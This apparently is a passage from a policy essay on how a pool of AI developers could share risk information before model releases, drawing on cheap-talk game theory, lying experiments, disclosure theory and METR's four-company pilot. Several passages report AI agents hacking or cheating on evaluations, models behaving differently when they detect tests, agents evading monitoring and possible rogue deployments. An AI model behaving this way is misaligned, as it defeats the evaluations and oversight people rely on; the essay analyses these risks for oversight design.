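Some pools might let members talk and then vote, with a release going ahead only if everyone agrees. Giving each member a veto can make the discussion less honest. Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2006) proved in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* that members can be fully honest before a vote that requires unanimity only if they all know that they would never disagree once they had the same information.

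Their example is a jury, but the argument applies easily to AI developers. Suppose three developers each run a test on a new model, and each test comes out clean or worrying. B and C will vote for release only if all three tests are clean, while A needs only one clean test. A's own test was worrying, and A expects B and C to report theirs honestly. A's report matters only if both of the other tests were clean, since otherwise B and C will block the release anyway. In that case A wants the release, and can get it by claiming that its own test was clean. The lie may help A and can't hurt it, because A can still vote no if the other tests turn out to be worrying too.

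If the pool instead needs unanimity to delay a release, the incentive is to overstate risk. A cautious developer with a clean test has a reason to report a worrying result, because it can still veto the delay if the others' reports change its mind.

Majority rule makes lying riskier if members are unsure of each other's leanings. Suppose A again hides a worrying test, and B and C, which also had worrying tests, are as bold as A. B and C now believe that one test was clean, so they vote for a release that none of the three would want if it knew all the results, and A can't stop them. The 2005 draft of the paper gives the condition under which this danger outweighs the gain from lying. If tests are right 80% of the time, honesty is best for every member when each puts the chance that any given other member is cautious between about 36% and 64%.

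When members have different leanings and know each other's, no voting rule can guarantee full honesty. Requiring members to declare commercial interests before a discussion could therefore make them less candid. But I don't expect secrecy about interests to help AI developers much, since rivals can usually guess who is about to launch.

Both results concern only full honesty, so members might still share some useful information before a unanimous vote. The results also assume that members can't prove what they say. Later work found that unanimity can be the better rule when they can.

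### Repetition and reputation

A developer that expects to join many assessments has a reason to remain believable. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (Kivinen and Kuzmics, 2025) studies agreements that a sender and receiver who meet repeatedly would not later want to renegotiate. The agreements it finds are compromises that favour the receiver. In the 100-day example, the developer might report its score truthfully and in return get, say, two of the five days it wants.

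Concern for its reputation can keep a developer honest only if lying puts its credibility at risk. If a developer would gain $400 million from a false report and sees a 5% chance of being caught, it will stay honest only if its future credibility is worth at least $8 billion.

A developer that misreports its risk is very unlikely to be caught when the event is rare. Suppose A believes that each of its releases carries a 6% risk but always reports 3.9%. Ten releases will pass without a catastrophe 54% of the time if the true risk is 6% and 67% of the time if it is 3.9%, so a clean record does little to show which figure is right. On average, it would take roughly 590 releases to gather 20-to-1 evidence against the false figure. Even a catastrophe would be weak evidence of lying, since it is only about 1.5 times as likely at 6% as at 3.9%. A catastrophe might also end both A and the pool before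 anyone could punish A by ignoring its next report.

A pool could build a record faster by asking about common events, such as how many serious jailbreaks outsiders will find in the next 30 days. That would help identify careless forecasters, but it would help less against a developer that tells the truth when little is at stake so that others will believe it when it misreports the risk of its most important release.

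Caring about reputation can even make reports worse. A developer that wants to look well informed may keep its estimate close to what everyone expects, because a surprising estimate is more likely to look like a mistake. The pool would then lose the surprising information that would be most useful.

### Recognising an uninformative pool

The simplest check is whether a developer's reports respond to new evidence. Suppose an outside evaluator shows that the developer's agents can evade monitoring. If the developer reports a 2% risk both before and after, it should be able to explain why the finding made no difference. Reports that change a lot may also be uninformative if the changes don't follow the evidence, since babbling can consist of random numbers.

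Reports that follow the launch calendar instead are a bad sign. A developer's estimates might fall shortly before its own releases and rise before its rivals', much as the German banks' estimates varied with what was at stake. Reports may also cluster at one end of the scale. In Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, senders who find lying somewhat costly still exaggerate, and many end up making the same extreme claim. Developers that want to look safe would similarly cluster at the lowest risk figure the pool accepts.

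Long runs of reassurance are harder to interpret. In the 100-day example, a developer that wants five days fewer would report "low" ten times in a row only about 0.2% of the time. One that wants 20 days fewer would do so 35% of the time, yet its rare alarms would still be informative. A pool that sees ten reassuring reports may therefore be hearing from a developer whose reports carry no information (babbling), or from a heavily biased one that would still report an extreme danger.

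Before opening the reports, the pool can also write down what it would decide without them. If the reports haven't changed any decisions after 20 releases, the pool's members are probably either telling it nothing new or being ignored.

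## Estimating how much honesty to expect without incentives

The limits on cheap talk described above rest on the assumption that a developer lies whenever it benefits from lying. In experiments, people are usually more honest than that, even when nobody can catch them. A pool that could count on the same honesty from AI developers would need fewer safeguards. But most of the experiments involve students with only a few dollars at stake, and participants are much less honest when they decide in groups.

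### Lying about a die

In *Lies in Disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008) asked students in Zurich to roll a die in private and report the number. Students earned the number they reported in Swiss francs (worth about $0.80 each), except that a 6 earned nothing. Nobody could tell whether a particular student had lied, but an honest group would report each number about a sixth of the time. Among 389 first-time participants, 35% reported a 5 and only 6.4% reported a 6.

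If nobody lies to lose money, everyone who reported a 6 was honest. Honest people roll a 6 one time in six, so the honest share of the group was about six times the 6.4% who reported a 6, or 39%. By similar reasoning, at most 22% would have claimed the full five francs whatever they rolled. Others told smaller lies. About 27% reported a 4, far more than the sixth expected from honest reports, perhaps because a 4 looks less suspicious than a 5. Neither tripling the payments nor hiding each person's report from the experimenters made a significant difference.

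Small lies are a bigger problem for a pool than for an experimenter. A student who reports a 4 gives up a franc to look honest, but in the three-developer example, developer A gives up nothing by reporting 3.9% instead of zero, because 3.9% is low enough to secure the release.

Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined data from 90 studies of this kind. The 44,390 participants came from 47 countries and gave up, on average, about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. In a typical study with a top payment of $1, participants took home an average of 62 cents, compared with 50 cents if everyone had been honest and $1 if everyone had lied to get the most money.

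### What holds people back

In *Deception*, Gneezy (2005) studied lies that harm a specific person, unlike lies about a die roll. One student knew how much each of two options would pay both players and told a second student, truthfully or not, which option would pay the second student more. The second student, who knew none of the payments, then chose an option. Gneezy ran three versions with 75 pairs each, and had other students pick one of the two options themselves, without sending a message.

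| Gain from lying | Victim's loss | Senders who lied | Students who took the gain when no lie was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 90% |

Roughly half of the people who would take money from someone else wouldn't lie to get it. They were less willing to lie when the victim lost more, but raising the liar's gain from $1 to $10 tripled the rate of lying.

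Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013) argue in *Deception* that guilt can explain this pattern, because people dislike leaving someone worse off than that person expected to be. If so, developers might feel more comfortable shading their risk assessments in a pool that openly assumes they all do, since nobody would be let down.

But guilt alone doesn't seem to explain the die rolls. Abeler and colleagues tested many explanations in new experiments with more than 1,600 people. In one, participants drew from an urn and reported whether they had drawn a winning ball. When the share of winning balls rose from 10% to 60%, the proportion of losers who claimed to have won rose by almost 30 percentage points. A false claim to have won attracts less suspicion when most people win. People also lied less when the experimenter could see what they had drawn. Only explanations that combined a wish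 to be honest with a wish to look honest fit all the results.

The wish to look honest would probably do little to keep a developer from underreporting risk. Most releases are presumably fairly safe, so a false report of low risk would look like the true ones.

### Saying more than theory allows

In cheap-talk experiments, senders tend to reveal more than self-interest would lead them to, and receivers tend to believe more than they should. Economists call this overcommunication. Cai and Wang (2003) measured it in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*. A computer picked 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 and showed it to a sender, who sent a message about it to a receiver. The receiver then chose a whole number from 1 to 9 and earned most by matching the secret number. The sender earned most if the receiver's choice exceeded the secret number by a fixed amount,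 called the bias, which the experiment set at four different levels. The players were mostly undergraduates at UCLA, and no two played each other more than once.

The table gives correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Each cell lists the prediction from the most informative equilibrium first, then the measured value.

| Bias | Secret number and message | Message and receiver's choice | Secret number and receiver's choice |
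|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.62 |
| 4 | 0 / 0.39 | 0 / 0.54 | 0 / 0.21 |

As theory predicts, messages carried less information about the secret number when the bias was larger. But at a bias of 4, where they should have carried none, they still carried some. At biases of 1.2 and 2, the extra honesty did not help receivers. Their choices followed the secret number less closely than theory predicts, because senders and receivers often misjudged each other's strategies.

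At a bias of 4, receivers trusted the messages too much. They earned 65.8 points a round on average, but would have earned 71.6 by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. Cai and Wang calculated that in a 31-round session at this bias, a receiver who believed every message would have averaged 58.2 points, and one who knew exactly how senders behaved would have averaged 76.6. A receiver with perfect information would have earned 110. So the senders' surplus honesty could close at most about an eighth of the gap between ignoring the messages and having perfect information, and only for a receiver who discounted the messages correctly.

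Senders may overcommunicate because they dislike lying or because they don't think the game through. The reason matters to a pool's designer because a frontier developer can hire people to think the game through.

Cai and Wang favour limited reasoning as the explanation. Of the 32 players in the long session, only two consistently told the truth as senders. Eight added the bias to the secret number, as if they expected receivers to believe them. Ten seemed to expect receivers to correct for that, and always sent a 9. Four chose the best reply to how receivers actually behaved, and the other eight fitted no type. A simulated mixture of these types came close to the measured correlations without assuming any dislike of lying. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, though, because the fit depends on treating the unclassified players as truthful half the time and random the other half.

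*Cheap Talk Games* provides some further support for limited reasoning. It repeated a five-number game with Taiwanese participants and found similar overcommunication. The same people came closer to the theoretical prediction when the game had only three numbers and was easier to work out. According to *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* (2025), the past 25 years of experiments suggest that senders often exaggerate naively, by adding something to the truth. Receivers can learn a lot from a sender who always adds the same amount, but a developer with a strategy team is unlikely to be so predictable.

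### Practice and competition

Evidence on whether people become less honest with practice is mixed. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi found that 111 people who took part twice lied more the second time. The share reporting one of the two best-paid numbers rose from 52% to 77%. In Abeler and colleagues' much larger collection of studies, lying was slightly less common when people reported repeatedly. Cai and Wang saw no trend over 31 rounds.

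Competition between senders may damage honesty more. *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016) reports an experiment in which two senders with private interests sent simultaneous messages to one receiver, who had to decide a single quantity. Both senders exaggerated more and more over time, and communication broke down. A and B could easily do the same.

Rival senders did better when the decision had two parts. Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, tested Battaglini's idea of relying on each expert for the part of a decision where its interests match the receiver's. Receivers learned more from two senders than from one, and how much they learned depended on whether such a match existed. This gives some support for asking A and B different questions instead of asking both for one number.

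### When the speaker is a firm

Several people usually work on a developer's report and discuss it before anyone signs it. Kocher, Schudy and Spantig (2016), in *I Lie?*, studied how discussion affects honesty. Their 273 participants in Munich watched a video of a die roll and reported the number. They were paid on the same scale as in the Zurich experiment, but in points worth two euros each. The experimenters knew which video each person had seen, so they could identify every lie.

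Participants first reported alone, and between 31% and 41% lied. In the next round, some reported alone again while others spent up to five minutes in an anonymous online chat with two people who had seen the same roll. Of those who stayed alone, 61.5% lied. The figure was 89.7% in groups whose members were paid only if all three reports matched, and 86.3% in groups whose members were paid separately, whether or not the reports matched. The chat itself therefore seems to account for most of the extra lying in groups.

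Honest members did little to prevent the lying. In groups where nobody had lied in the first round, 92% of members lied after the chat if they shared a payoff, and 79% did if they didn't. Some of these members had been honest in the first round only because they happened to see the best-paid number. The lying may be partly because of what was said in the chat, since the transcripts show members arguing for lying in 40 of the 78 groups and for honesty in only 19. The chat also convinced people that lying was common. Their estimate of the share of people in an earlier experiment who had claimed the top payment rose by more than 30 percentage points after the chat, compared with 13 among those who had worked alone.

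Groups lied less when someone argued for honesty, but the arguments may not have been the cause, because participants chose whether to argue. A safety team with the authority to object might have a similar effect inside a developer. However, the people chatting were strangers who had nothing to fear from disagreeing, and an employee whose shares' value depends on the launch has more reason to go along with colleagues.

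Professional identity may also matter. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business Culture and Dishonesty in the Banking Industry*, had 128 employees of a large international bank toss a coin ten times and report the results, with $20 at stake on each toss. Those who had first answered questions about their jobs reported winning 58.2% of tosses, compared with 51.6% for those who had answered questions about their leisure. Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019) repeated the experiment with bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region and found no significant effect. AI companies may not have a similar culture, since some of their staff joined because they were worried about catastrophe. Even the original effect, less than seven percentage points, is much smaller than the effect of a few minutes of chat in the Munich experiment.

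### From a few dollars to $400 million

The largest stake in the studies that Abeler and colleagues combined was $50, and A's stake is eight million times that. Abeler and colleagues argue that bigger payments are unlikely to turn everyone into a liar, because a one-dollar increase barely changed behaviour. On their scale, where 0 is what an honest group would earn and 1 is what a group would earn if everyone lied for the maximum, the average was 0.234. Each extra dollar lowered it by 0.005 in comparisons between studies and raised it by 0.003 in comparisons within them. Extended to larger stakes, the first estimate implies that a large enough payment would make everyone honest, and the second implies that everyone would lie for the maximum at about $255. Neither is credible, so the data offer little support for a prediction at stakes as large as A's.

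Even small stakes can change behaviour. Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017) note in *Incentives and cheating* that higher payments increase lying in games like Gneezy's, where the sender misleads another player, but had not done so in private die rolls. They suspected that people who roll a die still worry about exposure. In their own version, participants thought of a number, rolled a die, and reported whether the two matched, so nobody else could check the answer. People lied more in this version, and higher payments increased lying further. Outsiders likewise can't check a developer's private estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

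In most of these experiments, it is also obvious what counts as a lie. Someone who saw a 2 and reported a 5 knows they lied. But a developer's risk estimate rests on dozens of judgments, such as how much weight to give a worrying test result or how capable an attacker to assume. Its staff could settle each doubtful point in the company's favour, arrive at 3.9%, and never feel they had lied. The German banks may have come to understate their borrowers' risks in a similar way.

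Review by lawyers and executives probably makes false statements rarer in corporate documents, since a false statement can be used against the company in a lawsuit. But reviewers also cut alarming passages that the company has no duty to include. The resulting document may mislead even if every sentence in it is accurate. A dislike of lying does little to prevent this, because leaving out a passage doesn't require anyone to say something false.

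Language models may soon write many of these documents, and the percentages measured in people can't be used to estimate how honest the models' drafts will be. A company can adjust its instructions and regenerate a draft until it likes the result, so it chooses what to submit even if the model never writes a false sentence.

### How much to allow for

The average of three-quarters comes from a mixture of people who were fully honest, people who lied a little, and people who took everything they could. A pool with three members can't rely on such an average, particularly when one of them is pivotal. The average would be reassuring if every developer shaded its report a little. A would then lower its report only a quarter of the way from 6% to zero, to 4.5%. The mean would be 5.17%, and the delay would stand.

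It makes more sense to ask how often a developer would admit to a danger when it has a lot to lose by doing so. Suppose that 20% of new models are too dangerous to release, and that developers with safe models always say they are safe. If developers with dangerous models admitted it 39% of the time, the highest share of honest people that the Zurich results allow, an assurance of safety would lower the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 13%. If they admitted it only 10% of the time, roughly the rate of honesty in the Munich groups that shared a payoff, the assurance would lower it only to 18%. Knapp and Stelzeneder (2026) gave some receivers in an experiment a slider that does this kind of calculation, and a pool could give its members a similar tool.

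The Munich figure is the better guide to how honest a developer's official position will be, but it comes from stakes of only a few euros. For a release worth hundreds of millions of dollars, a designer should therefore assume no honest reporting without incentives, and the pool's rule should still work if every developer with a large stake reports whatever suits it. An unbacked assurance might justify a slightly lower estimate of the risk, but a model's release shouldn't depend on it.

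Designers can expect more honesty where little depends on the answer, as with routine reports of new jailbreaks. An admission that costs the developer money is also more credible than an assurance, since people in these experiments rarely lied to their own disadvantage. People were also much more honest alone than after a group discussion, so a pool could ask a developer's evaluators for separate written estimates before the company settles on its official one.

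## Pooling evidence in place of probability estimates

A pool can ask developers for verifiable evidence instead of their opinion of a risk. Verifiable evidence is material that others can check or reproduce, so a developer can withhold it but can't easily fake it. In the three-developer example, A turned 6% into 3.9% by reporting a different number. If the pool had asked for the transcripts of A's tests, A would have had to leave some out or forge them to mislead the pool.

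A missing test transcript is easier to deal with than a false probability, because developers in the pool who expect ten transcripts and receive seven can ask about the other three or assume the worst about them.

### Treating silence as bad news

Under favourable conditions, people will disclose nearly all their evidence if others assume the worst about whatever they withhold. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed this in 1981. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), their result is that people who can prove any true claim will reveal all their evidence in equilibrium.

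Suppose every developer has run a test, and its finding implies a risk of 2, 4, 6 or 8%, each equally likely. Each developer can disclose its finding or stay silent, and wants the other developers to think its risk is as low as possible. If they all stayed silent, the others would estimate each one's risk at the average, 5%. Developers that found 2% or 4% look safer than that if they disclose, so they do. The others can then infer that any silent developer found 6% or 8%, an average of 7%, so developers that found 6% also gain by disclosing. Only those that found 8% have no reason to disclose, so the others take silence to mean a risk of 8%.

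Economists call this process unravelling. It works without penalties or a dislike of lying, as long as developers expect the pool to draw the right conclusion from silence. The pool should draw the opposite conclusion when a rival is silent. B wants A delayed, so it will present any alarming evidence it has about A's model. If B could have tested the model and presents no such evidence, that is mildly reassuring.

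### Innocent reasons for silence

Unravelling can fail if some developers have nothing to disclose and can't prove it, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose half of all developers have no finding and their models have an average risk of 5%, while the rest are split equally among findings of 2%, 4%, 6% and 8%. Developers that found 2% or 4% still disclose, and those that found 6% or 8% stay silent along with the half that have no finding. The average risk among silent developers is (½ × 5 + ⅛ × 6 + ⅛ × 8) ÷ ¾, or 5.67%. A developer that found 6% therefore looks slightly better by saying nothing, so unravelling stops there. A third of the silent developers are withholding bad findings, and the other members of the pool can't identify them.

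| Developers with no finding | Findings withheld | How the pool reads silence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 8% |
| 10% | 8% | 7.1% |
| 30% | 8% | 6.1% |
| 50% | 6% and 8% | 5.7% |
| 90% | 6% and 8% | 5.1% |

In this example, a developer with a 6% finding will disclose it only if fewer than a third of developers have no finding. A pool can therefore get more disclosure by requiring every developer to run the same test and checking that they did, because no developer can then claim to have nothing to report.

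A duty to disclose doesn't work as well without a duty to test. If disclosure is voluntary and half of developers have no finding, a developer that tests in private can disclose a good result and bury a bad one. The pool will then put its risk at 4.33% on average, against 5.67% if it doesn't test, so it has good reason to test. (If every developer did this, few would lack a finding and silence would become suspicious again.) If the pool instead requires developers to disclose whatever they find but lets them skip the test, it would rate an untested model at 5%. Test results also average 5%, so testing wouldn't improve a developer's rating on average, and even a small cost, or a lawyer's worry about having a bad result on file, could persuade it not to look. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) considers, among other questions, whether sellers will test too little or too much.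 That is even harder to answer when outsiders can't see how much a sender tried to learn, as in the situation *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) analyses.

Disclosure can also harm a developer, for example by revealing a research method to competitors. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that such harm prevents unravelling only if it outweighs the benefit of disclosing. If the harm is equivalent to looking half a percentage point riskier, the developer with a 6% finding will still disclose it, because 6.5% is better than the 7% that the pool would otherwise assume. If the harm is equivalent to 2.5 points, that developer will stay silent even when the pool takes silence to mean 8%.

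Developers can also withhold findings when the pool makes only a yes-or-no decision. Suppose every developer has a finding of 2%, 4%, 6% or 8%, and the pool delays a release only if it puts the risk above 5.5%. If nobody discloses, the pool estimates 5% and lets everyone release, including the developers with 6% and 8%. Those with 2% and 4% can already release, so they have no reason to disclose and unravelling never starts. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) builds on earlier work showing that senders can withhold information in this way when the receiver has only a few possible actions. The pool can prevent this by announcing beforehand that it will delay any model with a missing result. The developers with 2% and 4% would then disclose, and the pool would have no reason to back down, since only those with findings above its threshold would stay silent.

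All of this assumes that the pool is suspicious enough of missing evidence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested whether people are in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* In their experiment, one player saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a second player or hide it. The second player earned more for guessing the number accurately, while the first earned more when the guess was high. Players tended to show high numbers and hide low ones. Many of the guessers were not sceptical enough when the number was hidden, unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. On average, the players who hid numbers predicted the guesses accurately, so they were right to expect to earn more by hiding them. A pool that judges catastrophic risk will get hardly any feedback, so it would do better to have a written rule for treating missing evidence than to rely on its members' scepticism.

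### What others can check about a model

A developer has different choices to make for different kinds of evidence about its AI model. In the table below, reasoning transcripts are the text a model writes while working through a problem.

| Evidence | What others can check | What the developer can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | How it behaves in tests that they design | Which version to provide, for how long, and with which safeguards on |
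| Full test logs | What the model did on each attempt | Which tests to run, how hard to try and when to stop |
| Reasoning transcripts | How the model appeared to reach an answer | Which transcripts to provide, and how to train the model's reasoning |
| Reproducible tests | Whether the same result comes up again | Which tests to release in this form |
| Tests agreed beforehand | Whether the developer ran all of them | How to prepare the model, and which tests to argue for |

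How hard a developer tries to elicit a dangerous capability can decide the test result. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous hacking task on 10% of attempts. A developer that makes five attempts has a 59% chance of seeing no successes, and can truthfully report that. With 50 attempts, the chance is only 0.5%. Better prompts, more computing time and better tools also raise the success rate, so a developer can keep it low by not using them. A developer can also affect the result by choosing when to stop testing. If a model has a 30% chance of passing a safety test by luck, a developer willing to run the test up to five times has an 83% chance of getting a pass it can report.

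Developers rarely release full logs, which would show the repeated runs but not the lack of effort. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) lists what an outsider would need to check common safety claims. If a company says that external testers found no added danger from chemical or biological weapons "above threshold", the reader needs the test protocol, the threshold and the reason for choosing it. Companies almost never publish the protocol or the reasoning, so a reader can't rule out that the company set the threshold after seeing the result.

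Reproducing a test isn't always enough either. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that models now distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in each. Rerunning the test would then produce the same misleadingly reassuring result. Reasoning transcripts can help reveal this, but they depend on how the developer trained the model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) includes, in its evidence on whether AI reasoning can be monitored, companies' statements that they did not intentionally train the reasoning to look legible, which are closer to cheap talk.

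Redaction brings back Dye's problem, because a developer can have an innocent reason to withhold information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of its safety information would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. That is surely true, but a rival can't tell whether a blacked-out paragraph protects a trade secret or hides a bad result. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that evidence too dangerous to publish should go to a confidential panel or approved auditors. If a developer won't show the evidence even to them, its paper may mention the claim that evidence supports as background, but may not use the claim to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release. A pool could adopt the same rule and treat as missing any evidence that no neutral reviewer has seen.

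### Selective results in practice

Companies do choose which of their genuine results to publish. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues found that a handful of companies could test several private versions of a model on the leaderboard and publish only the score they liked. They identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would on average be about two standard deviations too high, without anyone faking a result. A developer that wanted to look safe could likewise report only the lowest of 27 risk findings.

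A company can also choose how much of its uncertainty to disclose. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. The public sentence matched the central estimate but left out most of this uncertainty. That omission would matter in a pool where crossing a threshold of two triggered a delay.

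### Letting a rival run the tests

One way to stop a developer from choosing its own tests is to let a competitor choose them. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in early summer 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* reports that OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's tests covered jailbreaks, false statements, scheming, and whether a model follows the right instructions when instructions conflict, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. The Claude models generally did well on conflicting instructions and often declined to answer when they might have been wrong.

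The exercise showed that rivals can produce evidence about each other's models even when they are on bad terms. Engadget notes that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools the same month the results came out, over an alleged breach of its terms of service. But the models were already on the market, so neither company could delay its rival's launch by finding something alarming, or put its own launch at risk by letting its rival test its models.

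With a release at stake, the tester would have its own reasons to be selective. B could run 40 tests on A's model and show the pool only the worst three results. It might also leave out a flaw that its own model shares. The pool could reduce the first problem by requiring B to list its tests before running them and to submit every log. If A had to do the same, the pool would have tests chosen by a company hoping for a good result as well as by one hoping for a bad result. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic thought its 2025 results amounted to a risk estimate. OpenAI said the assessments were not full threat models, and Anthropic's team described the science of alignment evaluations as "new and far from mature".

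### METR's pool of evidence from four developers

The closest thing to a working pool is a pilot that METR, an independent evaluator, ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether the AI agents these companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission.

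Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw reasoning. Each also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was going. METR restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). METR then wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved what unpublished information it could disclose, and METR wrote one public report about all four.

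With access to the models, METR could choose many of the tests and see how the results came about. Its *Progress Report* lists six benchmarks, four of them METR's own, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. In some apparently successful runs of long tasks, the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated. Someone who received only the scores would have overestimated what the agents could do and missed the cheating.

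METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. It expected such deployments to become more robust in the coming months. It also took into account that it knew of no agent taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. That is reassuring only to the extent that the companies had looked for such cases and reported what they found, because METR still depended on them to learn of incidents inside their own systems.

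The companies had no right to approve the public report, though they received a draft a week before publication. METR calls this an improvement on earlier arrangements but says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Any company could have left without public notice until it approved the use of its unpublished information. This undermines the first step of unravelling, because readers can't become suspicious of a company they don't know took part. They can't tell from the report whether a fifth company started and then left.

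Redactions were hard to see too. METR mentioned them only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits that this judgment was subjective. It removed some interesting details that supported its main claims and did not note each removal. Because METR depends on good relations with the companies, it offered the silent exit and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

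These concessions may have been necessary to get four rivals to take part. A stricter pool could publish the list of participants on the first day, announce any departure, and give a general reason for every redaction. Some companies might then refuse to join, but their refusal would be visible.

The companies in the pilot also risked less by sharing evidence than they would in a pool that decides on releases. METR designed the pilot to be repeated periodically instead of before each launch, and its main conclusion was about the four companies' agents in general. Unfavorable evidence from one company therefore did little damage to that company in particular, which probably made it easier to be open. But a pool deciding whether A may release its model needs a conclusion about A, so A would have much more reason to be careful about what it handed over.

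METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. As of early December, it does not appear to have published a second four-company report, although it has continued to assess individual companies.

### Turning the evidence into a probability

Estimating the probability of a catastrophe takes judgement, even with a complete set of logs. Suppose A's model succeeds in 30% of simulated attacks on a power grid. To estimate the risk from this result, someone has to judge how likely a capable attacker is to try, how well success in a simulation carries over to real systems, and how likely a successful attack is to cause a catastrophe. A's honest judgements give a risk of 6%. If A lowers each of the three by 14%, the estimate falls to 3.8% and the release goes ahead, although A has not withheld or altered any evidence.

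People with no stake in a launch also disagree about such evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold. Much of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't easily form their own view.

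The difficulty is worst for the risk that humans lose control of AI. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment benchmarks may only show that models learned in training to do well on them. She thinks much more concrete evidence is what is most needed, published as fully as possible so that readers can judge the evaluators' reasoning as well as the companies' claims. Companies could do part of this by exchanging evidence privately, but she says this has been tried and is very difficult in practice.

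Evidence still limits how far a developer can shade. If reasonable readers of A's logs could put the risk anywhere between 4% and 9%, A can't credibly report 1%. But it can report 4%, and with B at 4% and C at 7%, that is just low enough for a release. If the logs supported nothing below 5%, A could not secure the release. So evidence removes the gain from shading in clear cases but leaves much of it in close ones.

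In close cases, it helps to ask developers to state each assumption behind their estimates separately. B and C can't say much about a 3.8% estimate on its own, but they can challenge A's assumption about how many attackers would try and work out their own figures from the same logs. They would skew their assumptions too, so a neutral evaluator should make a third set of estimates.

The pool could also skip the probability estimate and act on the test result. For example, it might delay any model that succeeds in more than 20% of 50 simulated attacks. Nobody could then skew the interpretation after the test, but developers would argue about the 20% beforehand, each with a fair idea of how its own next model would do. They could also train a model to score just under the limit on that test. Members would find it easier to agree on a sensible limit well before anyone has a model close to it,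 and the pool should keep some of the simulated attacks secret until the test.

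## Deciding who may see a warning

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access only to organisations that could use the model to fix such flaws, including its competitors Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) was a warning to people who defend software. It also reported that Mythos Preview had the highest scores of any model yet on a variety of coding tests, and gave the price participants would eventually pay.

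Two weeks later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed Mythos in Core Memory's podcast interview *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (2026). According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, he called the presentation "fear-based marketing" and compared it to building a bomb and then selling a shelter for $100 million. A warning can be true and still be good marketing. A competitor that reads the warning may also conclude that it has fallen behind and should hurry.

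### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI's next steps could be read as an example of this. A week after the warning, OpenAI gave thousands of security workers access to its cyber tools, including a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer restrictions. It released GPT-5.5 on 23 April and opened a specialised cyber version to vetted defenders on 7 May. Semafor's *OpenAI launches cybersecuity model to rival Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) described OpenAI's initiative as a response to Anthropic's.

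But the timing doesn't show that the warning changed OpenAI's plans. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) dates the access programme to February and never mentions Anthropic or Mythos. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites a source who said, only two days after the warning, that OpenAI was already finalising a restricted cyber product. OpenAI can hardly have trained GPT-5.5 in the 16 days between the warning and the model's release. Also, speeding up research adds to the danger, but giving defenders better tools doesn't.

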